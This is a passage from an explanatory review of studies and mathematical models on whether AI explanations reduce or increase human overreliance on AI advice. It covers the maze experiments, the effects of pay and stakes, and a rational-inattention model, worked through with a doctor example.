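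Increased acceptance doesn't prove that people ignored the content of the explanations. In this experiment, the explanations highlighted words in the review that supported the AI's answer. Someone could read a highlighted sentence of praise, stop before reaching a complaint at the end, and draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation they had read.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, although their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The drop in agreement suggests that people considered which answer the evidence supported, rather than responding only to the presence of highlighting.

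In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to trace what happens between an explanation and a bad decision. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. People answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was wrong half of the time. For 102 of the participants, the advice came with an explanation of how each feature of the car had affected it. Over the 12 decisions, people on average abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

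After the task, people rated the AI's transparency, its competence and its responsibility for the outcome. With the competence and responsibility ratings held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes of answer (an estimate of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both were linked to more harmful changes (0.211 and 0.217). The three estimates add up to +0.173, so greater perceived transparency went with slightly more harmful changes overall.

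Matschak and colleagues see explanations as having two opposing effects. People who understand the AI's reasoning can spot a flaw in it, but they may also come to think that the AI is competent and partly responsible for the decision. The point about responsibility is a useful addition to the cue claim, because people who see the AI as partly responsible have a reason to check its advice less, even if their opinion of that advice stays the same.

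The evidence for an effect of the explanations is much weaker. They raised the transparency rating only modestly (0.192), and multiplying this by 0.173 gives a near-zero effect on harmful changes, about 0.03. The plain correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the ratings, so trust might be a result of reliance and not its cause. Someone who had just followed the AI 12 times might rate it as competent and responsible for that reason.

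In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose another way explanations can do harm. In their theory, an explanation prompts people to question their own judgment, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control. People disengage once their sense of control falls far enough. The theory gives the rate of change in sense of control as 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*², where *I* is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5. Sense of control therefore rises when *I* is below about 1.5 and falls when it is higher. When *I* is 4, the rate is −0.26, and the theory predicts that the average person will disengage after about 25 minutes.

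These proposals have not been measured in people. Margondai and Mouloua chose the numbers to be consistent with earlier research. Their simulated users follow the same equations that the simulations are meant to test, so the simulations check the mathematics but not whether people behave this way. The formula for decision quality assumes that quality rises and then falls as information increases, and the conclusion that a moderate amount of explanation is best follows from that assumption. The formula also gives a quality of zero when there is no explanation, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants did as well with confidence alone as with explanations.

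The theory also explains overreliance poorly. Margondai and Mouloua count people as disengaged when they stop using the AI, and list accepting fewer recommendations as a sign of disengagement. A person who is overloaded in this sense would reject more advice, including good advice. To explain why people accept wrong recommendations, the theory would need to add that tired users give in to the AI instead of abandoning it.

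### How reading times could separate the claims

The overload and cue claims both predict that an explanation can increase overreliance, so finding more overreliance does not show which is right. They differ on what the doctor does during the 40 seconds and what a designer should change.

| | Overload | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the 100-word paragraph | About 25 seconds | A second or two |
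| Time left for the X-ray | About 15 seconds | Almost all of it, if the doctor uses it |
| Effect of cutting the paragraph to 20 words | 20 more seconds for the X-ray, so more errors caught | Little change |
| Remedy | Shorten the explanation, or point out what is unusual about the case | Remove the explanation, or make it look different when the advice is doubtful |

No experiment described here settles the matter by measuring reading separately. Lage and colleagues timed whole questions, which people could answer only by using the explanation, so their results show how long reading takes when people have to do it. Herm also timed whole tasks, without separating time on the explanation from time on the X-ray. Matschak and colleagues report only the total time for all 12 decisions, which averaged 13.65 minutes. Bansal and colleagues report typical times of about 17 seconds for a review and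 a minute for a law school question, but these don't show whether explanations slowed people down. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues inferred overload from the prices people gave.

Herm's times are the most informative, because it is hard to call students overloaded when they take half as long with a highlighted area. But they may have been faster because they trusted the highlighting or, as people who stress the effort of checking would argue, because it made checking easier.

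The two processes can also happen in sequence. The doctor might read for five seconds, get lost and then take the paragraph's length as a good sign. To detect this, an experimenter would have to vary the content as well as record the reading, for example by giving some doctors a sound paragraph and others an empty one of the same length. If doctors gave up on both after five seconds and accepted wrong advice equally often, the content would have made no difference.

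The recording need not be difficult. Matschak and colleagues recommend tracking people's eyes or mouse movements, and an experimenter could also reuse Payne and colleagues' hidden boxes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest a similar design, which hides a model's workings until the user asks for them. This would save time for people who don't want the explanation and record who opened it. It might not remove the cue, though, because a button marked "show reasons" also suggests that the system has good reasons.

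## The view that people weigh the cost of checking

A doctor may ignore the reasons on the screen because reading them doesn't seem worth the time, even if the doctor is neither overloaded nor impressed by them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people accept advice unchecked when the likely benefit of checking doesn't seem to justify the effort. They see overreliance as a choice, though often not a conscious one.

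Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments rarely found that explanations reduced overreliance because the explanations saved people little work. People can judge whether a beer review is positive without help, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, while the written reasons for an answer to a law school question can be as hard to follow as the question. An explanation that saves no effort gives people no new reason to check. But this interpretation was made after the results were known, so it needed a test with explanations that clearly did save effort.

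### Three strategies and what they cost

Someone who receives AI advice can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it. Each strategy takes some time and effort, and its benefit depends on how often it leads to the right decision. According to this view, people tend to use the strategy whose benefit most outweighs the time and effort it takes.

Suppose the emergency doctor gains 100 points for a right decision about antibiotics and none for a wrong one, and loses half a point for each second she takes. The aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. If she checks its advice, she catches 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and never rejects a right one. The table leaves out the time it takes to accept the advice, which is about a second.

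| Strategy | Right decisions in 100 | Seconds per case | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it alone | 85 | 60 | 85 − 30 = 55 |
| Check, using the paragraph | 95 | 40 | 95 − 20 = 75 |
| Check, using a shaded patch | 95 | 20 | 95 − 10 = 85 |
| Accept | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If the aid offers only the paragraph, the doctor does best to accept everything, so overreliance is 100%. The patch halves the time needed for checking, which makes checking the best strategy and cuts overreliance to 25%. Checking adds 15 points to the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds. Cutting the time from 40 seconds to 32 would not change the doctor's choice, but cutting it from 32 to 28 would.

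Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the choice between accepting advice and doing the task alone as a formula. Let *a* be the chance that the aid is right and *h* the chance that the person is right alone. Let *c* be the cost of the person's effort and *s* the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. Compared with being wrong every time at no effort, accepting is worth *a* × *s* and doing the task alone is worth *h* × *s* − *c*. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

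*a* ≥ *h* − *c*/*s*.

The doctor is right 85% of the time alone, but the effort takes 30 points out of 100 off her result. She would do no worse by accepting advice from an aid that was right only 55% of the time. Holstein and colleagues point out that even a person with perfect information would sometimes follow an aid less accurate than they are. When the task takes less effort or more is at stake, the aid's accuracy must be closer to the person's own for its advice to be worth accepting.

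### The maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their view in five online studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits led out, and a simulated AI suggested one. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80% so that nobody would gain much by following it blindly. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave as its explanation went through a wall.

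The mazes were small (10 squares a side), medium (25) or large (50). The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the statistical model's own scale, not in percentage points, so they show the direction of an effect better than its practical size. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Study | Change | Maze | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
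|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Same | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Same | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Same | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 3 | Path that stops at the wall instead of no explanation | Large | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
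| 4 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Without the path, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, as expected if people check less when checking is harder. The path clearly reduced overreliance only in large mazes.

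Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, and suggest they did not find one because these mazes were not hard enough. But the intervals for small and medium mazes are both wide enough to include the effect found in large ones. The study is good evidence that a highlighted path helps in a large maze, but weaker evidence that it helps more there than in smaller mazes.

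In Study 2, the researchers gave another 170 people the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", beside the maze. They compared this group with the people in Study 1 who had seen the highlighted path. The written directions led to more overreliance in both medium and large mazes. To use them, a person had to trace every turn, which is about as much work as solving the maze.

The directions didn't lead to more overreliance than no explanation did. This is evidence against the cue claim, which predicts that they would. But a list of turns doesn't sound like an argument, and a fluent paragraph might have more influence.

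Study 3 made the AI's mistakes easier to see. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where the AI had crossed a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was tiny and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions. The colour also practically marked the error, which no real aid could do without already having detected it. The result therefore shows that people reject advice they know to be bad, but it is little evidence of how hard they will look for a mistake.

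Study 4 varied the reward for a correct answer instead of the effort of checking. Its 114 participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance in a new group of people, which makes this effect the best-supported finding of the five studies.

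In Study 5, the researchers measured how much people valued an explanation. Each of the 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only a suggestion and 50 credits for solving one with an explanation as well. If they took the explanation, the next offer for that option fell to 25 credits, and if they refused it, the offer rose to 75. After five choices, the researchers took the amount a person was willing to give up as the value of the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (about two cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

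These prices match the pattern of overreliance in the earlier studies. They show that people prefer explanations that save them work. But someone could pay for an explanation because it makes the task more comfortable and still not use it to look for errors.

The main measures in these studies did not include the time people spent checking. The researchers based their assumptions about the effort of checking on the size of the maze and the form of the explanation, so when the medium mazes produced no clear effect, they could conclude that the explanations had saved too little effort. If they had timed the checking first and predicted the results from those times, a failed prediction would have been harder to explain away.

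Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun with a more realistic task. In two earlier studies, people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers ended both studies early because no large effect appeared. They concluded that skimming five paragraphs was too easy. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text without highlighting mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. This fits their view, but explanations reduced overreliance only after the researchers switched to a task where an explanation could save much more work.

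### Raising the stakes

Later experiments partly support the finding about pay. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a study of 853 people in which paying for correct answers improved accuracy only when people had AI advice. The researchers attribute the improvement to people overriding the advice more often.

Holstein and colleagues paid some participants extra for solving problems themselves instead of accepting an AI's advice. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's answer and its confidence. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. Another earned three pence per correct answer, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The last group earned three pence per correct answer, plus six more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves and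 the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted without trying to solve the photograph | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance of the AI's advice, but some of the drop came from participants who already agreed with the AI and admitted choosing to "solve" photographs just to collect the bonus. People who weigh costs and benefits would do this if the bonus rewarded the appearance of effort. The targeted bonus worked better because it rewarded people for thinking about cases where their judgment was more likely to help.

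Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes can also lead people to accept more wrong advice, even though they take longer to decide. Fifty-two people diagnosed invented creatures from pictures, with AI advice that came without explanations and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The high-stakes group believed that they could lose a £4.50 bonus and that the disease was life-threatening. The low-stakes group believed that they could lose £1.50 and that the disease was mild.

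Higher stakes should reduce overreliance only if extra effort helps people find the AI's errors. Johnson suggests that the creatures were so hard to judge that participants could not check their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure. The two groups also rated the diagnosis as equally important, so it is unclear how much the stakes changed what people cared about.

### What a deadline should change

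None of the five maze studies varied time pressure, and Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes. But the view leads to predictions about deadlines, because each second matters more under a deadline.

Suppose the waiting room fills up and the doctor now loses one point per second instead of half a point. The 20-second patch becomes more valuable, because the 40 seconds it saves over doing the task alone are now worth 40 points instead of 20. An explanation that takes 80 seconds to check becomes a worse choice, because it takes 20 seconds longer than the task itself and the doctor now loses 20 points in that time instead of ten.

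The deadline favours accepting the advice even more, because accepting takes almost no time. Checking with the patch is now worth 75 points (95 − 20), while accepting is still worth 80. The longest check worth making has fallen from 30 seconds to 15, so the doctor stops checking, even though using the patch is much quicker than doing the task alone. A patch that took five seconds to check would still be worth using, at 90 points. If haste also makes the doctor miss more errors, a check has to be even shorter to be worth making.

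With the same numbers, replacing the paragraph with the 20-second patch changes whether the doctor checks only if a second is worth between about 0.38 and 0.75 points to her. Below that range she checks with either explanation, and above it she checks with neither. A quicker explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most under moderate time pressure, and an experiment that compares only a relaxed condition with an extremely rushed one could miss the benefit.

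Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This preference makes sense if time is short, because a doctor can read a validation study once and rely on it for many patients.

### Explanations that do not show their own errors

Anyone who follows a maze explanation's highlighted path to a wall knows that the path is impossible, without having to solve the maze. A shaded patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the aid, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. Few real explanations work like the maze path, and people who think explanations seldom contain the information needed for checking would stress this. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unusually good, and in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance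 Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task.

An explanation that is quick to read but doesn't reveal errors may take the place of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes while they considered AI advice about a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked at the explanation and less at the plan. They accepted about as much advice as they did without explanations and were no more confident in their decisions. The researchers suspect that people read the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

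In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers about documents were true. Showing them either relevant passages or a language model's explanation along with the document made them more efficient, and no less accurate, than showing them the document alone. But the explanations increased reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it. Both aids made judging quicker, so the time saved can't explain their different effects on reliance.

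A source passage lets the reader check the answer against it, whereas a written explanation can repeat the answer's mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly suggests that sources make checking easier, while explanations may only make an answer feel complete. The effort that matters is therefore that of finding out whether the advice is right, which can be hard even when the explanation takes two seconds to read.

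### Explanations that people avoid or undervalue

If people weighed costs and benefits well, they would seek out any explanation worth more to them than it cost. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports two experiments in which they did not. In the main one, participants acted as loan officers and helped decide how a private US lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them.

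Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid were more likely than the others to look at the ratings but less likely to look at the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanations. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. Participants with a bonus apparently preferred not to learn that the AI had marked someone down for being a woman or not being white. When explanations did reveal this, participants were more likely to override the AI.

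A financial stake made people less willing to look at explanations, although higher pay had reduced overreliance in the mazes. The two results are compatible if people weigh the discomfort of checking as well as the time and effort. The loan officers also didn't give up accuracy by avoiding the explanations, which might have shown that following the AI was unfair but not that it was unprofitable.

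Chan's other experiment did concern accuracy. The AI had labelled a loan applicant high risk, and participants predicted whether the applicant had repaid. Under the preregistered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), they could bid for a one-line explanation giving the main reason for the label. They bid once, then received a free note and bid again. According to the note, the applicant had spent a two-year employment gap on an accredited training course, whereas most gaps in the AI's data followed a dismissal.

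The note made the explanation more useful. If the label was based mainly on the gap, the AI had probably misjudged the applicant, and if it was based on something else, the warning still applied. The doctor would be in the same position if she knew that the shadow on the X-ray was an old scar and could find out whether the aid had based its advice on that shadow. Yet the participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among people who had been shown step by step what the explanation would mean in each case.

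Everyone bid without the note first, so part of the fall in bids might reflect waning interest in an offer they had already seen, though that can't explain why the guided group bid more the second time. People seem not to have worked out on their own how the explanation would combine with what they already knew.

Defenders of the cost-benefit view can reply that the choice is strategic but misjudged. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as acting on the costs and benefits they perceive, which may be wrong. Suppose the doctor believes the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, when the true figure is 80. If she still expects to catch three-quarters of its mistakes, checking seems to add 7.5 points instead of 15. At half a point per second, that gain justifies only 15 seconds of checking, so she ignores the 20-second patch. Her decision is sensible given what she believes, but it leaves her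 five points worse off per case.

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) develop this idea without new data in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*. They argue that people ask whether an explanation will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding, and that they often misjudge the answers. Someone who thinks an aid is nearly always right sees little point in reading its explanations, and someone who has used it for weeks may wrongly assume they already know how it works.

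The reply makes the view more realistic but also harder to refute, since almost any behaviour is sensible given some mistaken belief. To test the view, researchers could ask people how often they expect the aid to be wrong and how long they think checking will take, then see whether the answers predict who checks. If they do, making explanations quicker will not be enough for users who see no reason to open them. Another approach, suggested by Chan's guided participants, is to show people in advance how an explanation could change their decision.

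## A mathematical model of explanation under limited attention

The doctor's table of strategies treated checking as a single step that took a fixed amount of effort. In practice, she can look at the X-ray for five seconds or fifty, and stop when she feels sure enough. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, published in *Management Science*, models this kind of checking mathematically. The model predicts that the same explanation can save effort for someone with time to spare and create extra work for someone in a hurry.

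### Thinking at a price

The model belongs to rational inattention, a branch of economics that grew out of work by Christopher Sims in 2003. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2020) describes it as combining insights about human limitations with economists' usual assumption that people make the best choice open to them. People can't take in everything, so they choose how much to think, and choose well given the effort it takes.

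To put a price on thinking, the theory needs a unit for it. The usual one comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a person gives one of two possibilities a probability of µ, the entropy is

H(µ) = −µ ln µ − (1 − µ) ln(1 − µ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when the person is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when the two possibilities seem equally likely. The amount of thinking is the amount by which it lowers entropy on average, in units called nats. Settling an even yes-or-no question for certain takes 0.693 nats, while becoming 88% sure of the answer takes less than half of that.

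The model deducts λ (lambda) for each nat of information, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Time pressure and harder cases raise λ. Higher stakes lower it, because λ measures the effort of thinking relative to the value of being right.

Suppose the doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia, and λ is 0.5. Certainty would cost her 0.35 and leave her with 0.65. If she stops once she is 88% sure either way, she pays only 0.16 and keeps 0.72. In general, stopping at a certainty of *b* is worth *b* − λ(0.693 − H(*b*)). Raising *b* slightly adds to her accuracy at a rate of 1 and to her costs at a rate of λ ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)). The best stopping point is where the two rates are equal:

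*b* = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1).

The lower limit is 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1), which is one minus the upper limit. Boyacı and colleagues showed in *Human and Machine*, an earlier paper from 2024, that the same two limits apply wherever a person's initial belief lies between them. She thinks until her belief reaches one of the limits, or decides at once if it is already outside them. The limits are 12% and 88% when λ is 0.5, and 27% and 73% when λ is 1, so a hurried doctor settles for less certainty and more often decides at once.

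Whenever the doctor does think, her accuracy therefore equals the upper limit, whatever she believed at first. Her starting belief affects only how much thinking she needs and which answer she is more likely to reach.

Good information can therefore create work. *Human and Machine* studies an aid whose information is accurate but sometimes incomplete. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia and λ is 1. A 20% chance is below the lower limit, so the doctor gives nobody antibiotics, spends no effort and is right 80 times. Then a machine reads a test that is positive for all 20 patients with pneumonia and for 20 of the others. The 60 patients who test negative don't have pneumonia, so the doctor doesn't need to think about them. Each patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of pneumonia, so she has to think about those 40. She is now right about 89 times, but she also gives antibiotics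 to about five people who don't need them. Boyacı and colleagues proved that this kind of aid always improves overall accuracy, but can increase one type of error and can add effort for people whose attention is already most limited.

### An aid that may be guessing

*Beyond the Black Box* replaces this reliable machine with one that makes recommendations and may be bad at it. The model has three quantities besides λ:

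- µ, the prior, is how likely the doctor thinks pneumonia is before she sees any advice.
- θ (theta) is the chance that the aid is good. A good aid is always right, and a bad one guesses, so it is right half the time.
- ξ (xi), the explainability, is how well explanations separate good aids from bad ones, from 1/2 (no use) to 1 (perfect).

An explanation is either reassuring or doubtful. A good aid gives a reassuring one with probability ξ, and a bad aid gives a doubtful one with the same probability. The explanation therefore gives the doctor direct evidence about whether the aid is good, but only indirect evidence about the patient.

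Let µ be 0.5, θ be 0.3 and ξ be 0.9. The table sorts 1,000 recommendations to treat for pneumonia.

| | Reassuring explanation | Doubtful explanation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a good aid | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| From a bad aid | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Patients who have pneumonia | 305 of 340 (90%) | 345 of 660 (52%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |

Without an explanation, the recommendation raises the doctor's belief from 50% to 65%. A reassuring explanation takes it on to 90%, and a doubtful one brings it back almost to where she started. The general formula for her belief after a positive recommendation and a reassuring explanation is

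[µθξ + ½µ(1 − θ)(1 − ξ)] / [µθξ + ½(1 − θ)(1 − ξ)].

The first term in the numerator covers good aids and the second covers bad aids that happen to be right. For a doubtful explanation, ξ and 1 − ξ change places. After a negative recommendation and a reassuring explanation, the doctor's belief that the patient has pneumonia is

½µ(1 − θ)(1 − ξ) / [(1 − µ)θξ + ½(1 − θ)(1 − ξ)],

and ξ and 1 − ξ again change places if the explanation is doubtful. With these numbers the four beliefs are 90%, 52%, 10% and 48%.

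### The same explanation with and without a hurry

The next table applies the stopping rule to these beliefs for an unhurried doctor (λ = 0.5) and a hurried one (λ = 1). It gives overreliance as a share of the wrong recommendations and underreliance as a share of the right ones, whereas Boyacı and colleagues count both as shares of all decisions.

| | Unhurried, no explanation | Unhurried, explanation | Hurried, no explanation | Hurried, explanation |
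|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thinking (nats) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Right decisions | 88.1% | 88.6% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Overreliance | 24% | 22% | 63% | 38% |
| Underreliance | 5.6% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

On average, the explanation reduces the unhurried doctor's thinking by about a fifth and increases the hurried doctor's by about a tenth. A doubtful explanation moves each doctor's belief away from the limit, which adds about 0.045 nats of thinking. A reassuring explanation takes both of them past the limit, so they stop at once. This saves the unhurried doctor 0.28 nats but the hurried one only 0.065, because she would have done very little thinking anyway. Doubtful explanations are about twice as common as reassuring ones here, so for the hurried doctor the extra thinking outweighs the saving.

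She still thinks much less than her unhurried colleague but gains more from the explanation, which raises her accuracy by more than five points and her colleague's by half a point. The extra thinking doesn't leave her worse off, since she does it only because it is worth the effort. Boyacı and colleagues proved that, as long as reading takes no effort, accuracy minus the effort of thinking never falls when explainability rises.

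Most of the doctor's gain comes from a 25-percentage-point drop in overreliance. But she also rejects more good advice, because half of a bad aid's recommendations are right and she will sometimes dismiss one of these after learning that the aid is probably guessing.

### The general results

The theorems extend this pattern to other values. When explainability is low, explanations reduce effort but do not change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Above a certain level, more explainability lowers overreliance, raises underreliance and improves accuracy.

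The stopping rule causes the flat stretch. If ξ is 0.8, the unhurried doctor's belief after a positive recommendation is 82% or 55%, depending on the explanation. Both are between her limits of 12% and 88%, so she keeps thinking until she reaches one of them, as she would have done without an explanation. Her accuracy stays at 88.1%, while her average thinking falls from 0.28 to 0.24 nats. Explanations begin to change her decisions only when a reassuring one is convincing enough to make her stop, which happens at a ξ of about 0.88 for her and about 0.67 for the hurried doctor. An experiment that compares accuracy with and without explanations could therefore find no difference among unhurried participants, even though the explanations had reduced how much they had to think.

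Effort falls at first as explainability increases, but if the aid is more likely to be bad than good, effort rises again as explainability approaches its maximum. *Beyond the Black Box* concludes that explanations increase total effort when the person is short of time, the task is complex and the person doubts the aid. In a variant where a good aid must give up some accuracy to be explainable, some levels of explainability increase effort however difficult thinking is for the person. Boyacı and colleagues also modelled decisions in which one mistake is worse than the other, as missing a case of pneumonia might be, and the effects on reliance kept the same direction.

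How good the explanations look depends partly on how reliance errors are measured. In the main model, overreliance exceeds underreliance until explainability is perfect, when the two are equal. But this measure includes some errors the person would have made alone, the same weakness that led Schemmer and colleagues to ask for a first answer. After subtracting those errors, Boyacı and colleagues found that underreliance can exceed overreliance when explainability is high.

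The main theorems assume that a recommendation alone leaves the person unsure enough to think, so they don't cover someone who would accept the advice without any thought. In the example, this assumption fails when λ passes about 1.6, because a belief of 65% is then above the upper limit. At a λ of 1.8, the doctor accepts every recommendation that comes without an explanation, so overreliance is 100%. With the explanation, the same formulas give about 50%, because a doubtful explanation is enough to start her thinking. If the model is right about such people, an honest explanation that takes no effort to process does the most good for those who would otherwise not check at all.

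### If reading also costs attention

So far, the model has assumed that the doctor absorbs the explanation without effort. This assumption suits a shaded patch better than a 100-word paragraph. Boyacı and colleagues dropped it in an extension of the model, which they illustrate with the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a highlighted path takes little effort to process and written directions take a lot.

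In the extension, a separate parameter, λₑ, measures the effort of reading each nat of the explanation. The person reads the explanation only if λₑ is below a threshold, and otherwise behaves as if there were no explanation. The threshold is her gain from the explanation, in accuracy and saved thinking, divided by the information it contains. In the doctor's case, the explanation contains 0.078 nats. It is worth 0.039 to the unhurried doctor and 0.049 to the hurried one, so their thresholds are about 0.50 and 0.63 per nat.

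Counting the effort of reading weakens the claim that explanations save effort for people with time. The unhurried doctor's total effort falls only if reading takes less than about 0.43 units of effort per nat. Between 0.43 and 0.50, she still reads the explanation to be more accurate, but she uses more effort in total than she would without it.

The prediction for the hurried doctor could change more. In Boyacı and colleagues' illustration, the effort of reading stays at 0.2 while the effort of thinking varies, but a deadline would presumably raise both. Suppose that reading always takes 80% as much effort per nat as thinking. For the unhurried doctor, reading then takes 0.40, which is below her threshold, so she reads. For the hurried doctor it takes 0.80, which is above her threshold, so she skips the explanation and her overreliance rises from 38% back to 63%. This is an inference from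 the formulas, not one of the theorems. If it is right, time pressure first makes an explanation more useful and then stops people from reading it, much as the simpler calculation with points and seconds suggested.

The extension's reading price is open to question because it applies to the information an explanation contains, not to its length. At a reading price of 0.40, the unhurried doctor would read the explanation with a ξ of 0.9 and ignore a perfect one, because the perfect one contains twice as much information but is less than twice as beneficial. The model would also apply no penalty for reading an explanation with no information. But a real paragraph with no information takes as long to read as a useful one of the same length, and the reader may not know which it is until the end. Even this form of the model therefore omits the burden of reading useless text, which is central to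 the overload claim.

### Whether people think and update this way

The model assumes that the doctor knows how often aids are bad and how often a bad aid sounds reassuring, and that she draws exactly the right conclusion. Much of the benefit of explanations depends on this assumption. If a language model writes an equally reassuring paragraph for every recommendation, the paragraphs carry no information, and a doctor who knew this would ignore them. But if she reads each one as though ξ were 0.9, her belief rises to 90% every time, so she stops thinking and accepts every recommendation. She is then right in 65% of cases. Without the paragraphs she would have been right in 88% if unhurried and 73% if hurried, so they do more harm when she has time to check.

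So in the model an explanation can mislead a reader only if she is wrong about ξ, and Boyacı and colleagues assume she isn't. People deciding with AI advice do fall short of such a standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results of earlier experiments with what a rational decision maker would have achieved. In one of these experiments, by Lai and Tan, explanations could improve people's decisions, but the participants still did worse than the lower of the framework's two rational standards. Chan's bidders had trouble with the same kind of reasoning, offering less for an explanation after it had become more useful to them.

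The stopping rule also requires people to know how sure they ought to be. *Knowing (Not) to Know* distinguishes metacognitive monitoring, which is judging how likely one is to succeed at a task, from metacognitive control, which is using that judgment to decide whether to put in more effort or hand the task to an AI system. A doctor who feels 88% sure when she should be 70% sure will stop too early, however well she weighs further effort against its benefits.

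Economists have doubts about the entropy cost. According to *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), this cost has been the usual choice since Sims, but Dean and Neligh rejected one of its implications in a perceptual task in 2023. Roughly, it implies that people should do equally well in all situations that call for the same choice and have the same payoffs, even if some are much harder to recognize. The doctor would need the same effort to identify a faint shadow as an obvious one. With only two possible states, patient ill or patient well, the model can represent this difference in difficulty only by giving each case its own λ.

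*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) found another departure. Participants could count coloured balls on a grid and also received a signal from a peer. Some spent at least ten seconds on the grid and still switched their guess. Models with this kind of cost rule that out, because in them a person who makes the effort to get information gets enough of it to act on. The researchers suggest that people may have tried to count, failed to get a clear answer and fallen back on the peer, which could be rational if thinking gets harder the longer it goes on. Someone who starts to check an aid's recommendation, gets stuck and accepts it anyway would be doing the same thing, and would miss any error despite the effort.

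A fixed deadline creates a similar problem. Putting a price on time works well for a crowded waiting room, where the doctor can always take another ten seconds if the case deserves it. But if she has only 40 seconds, she can't take any longer, however much the case deserves it. A doubtful explanation that arrives in the last few seconds would leave her less sure of the advice, with no time to resolve her doubts. She would have to either accept a recommendation she distrusts or reject it on little more than a guess.

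## The view that people do not engage unless made to

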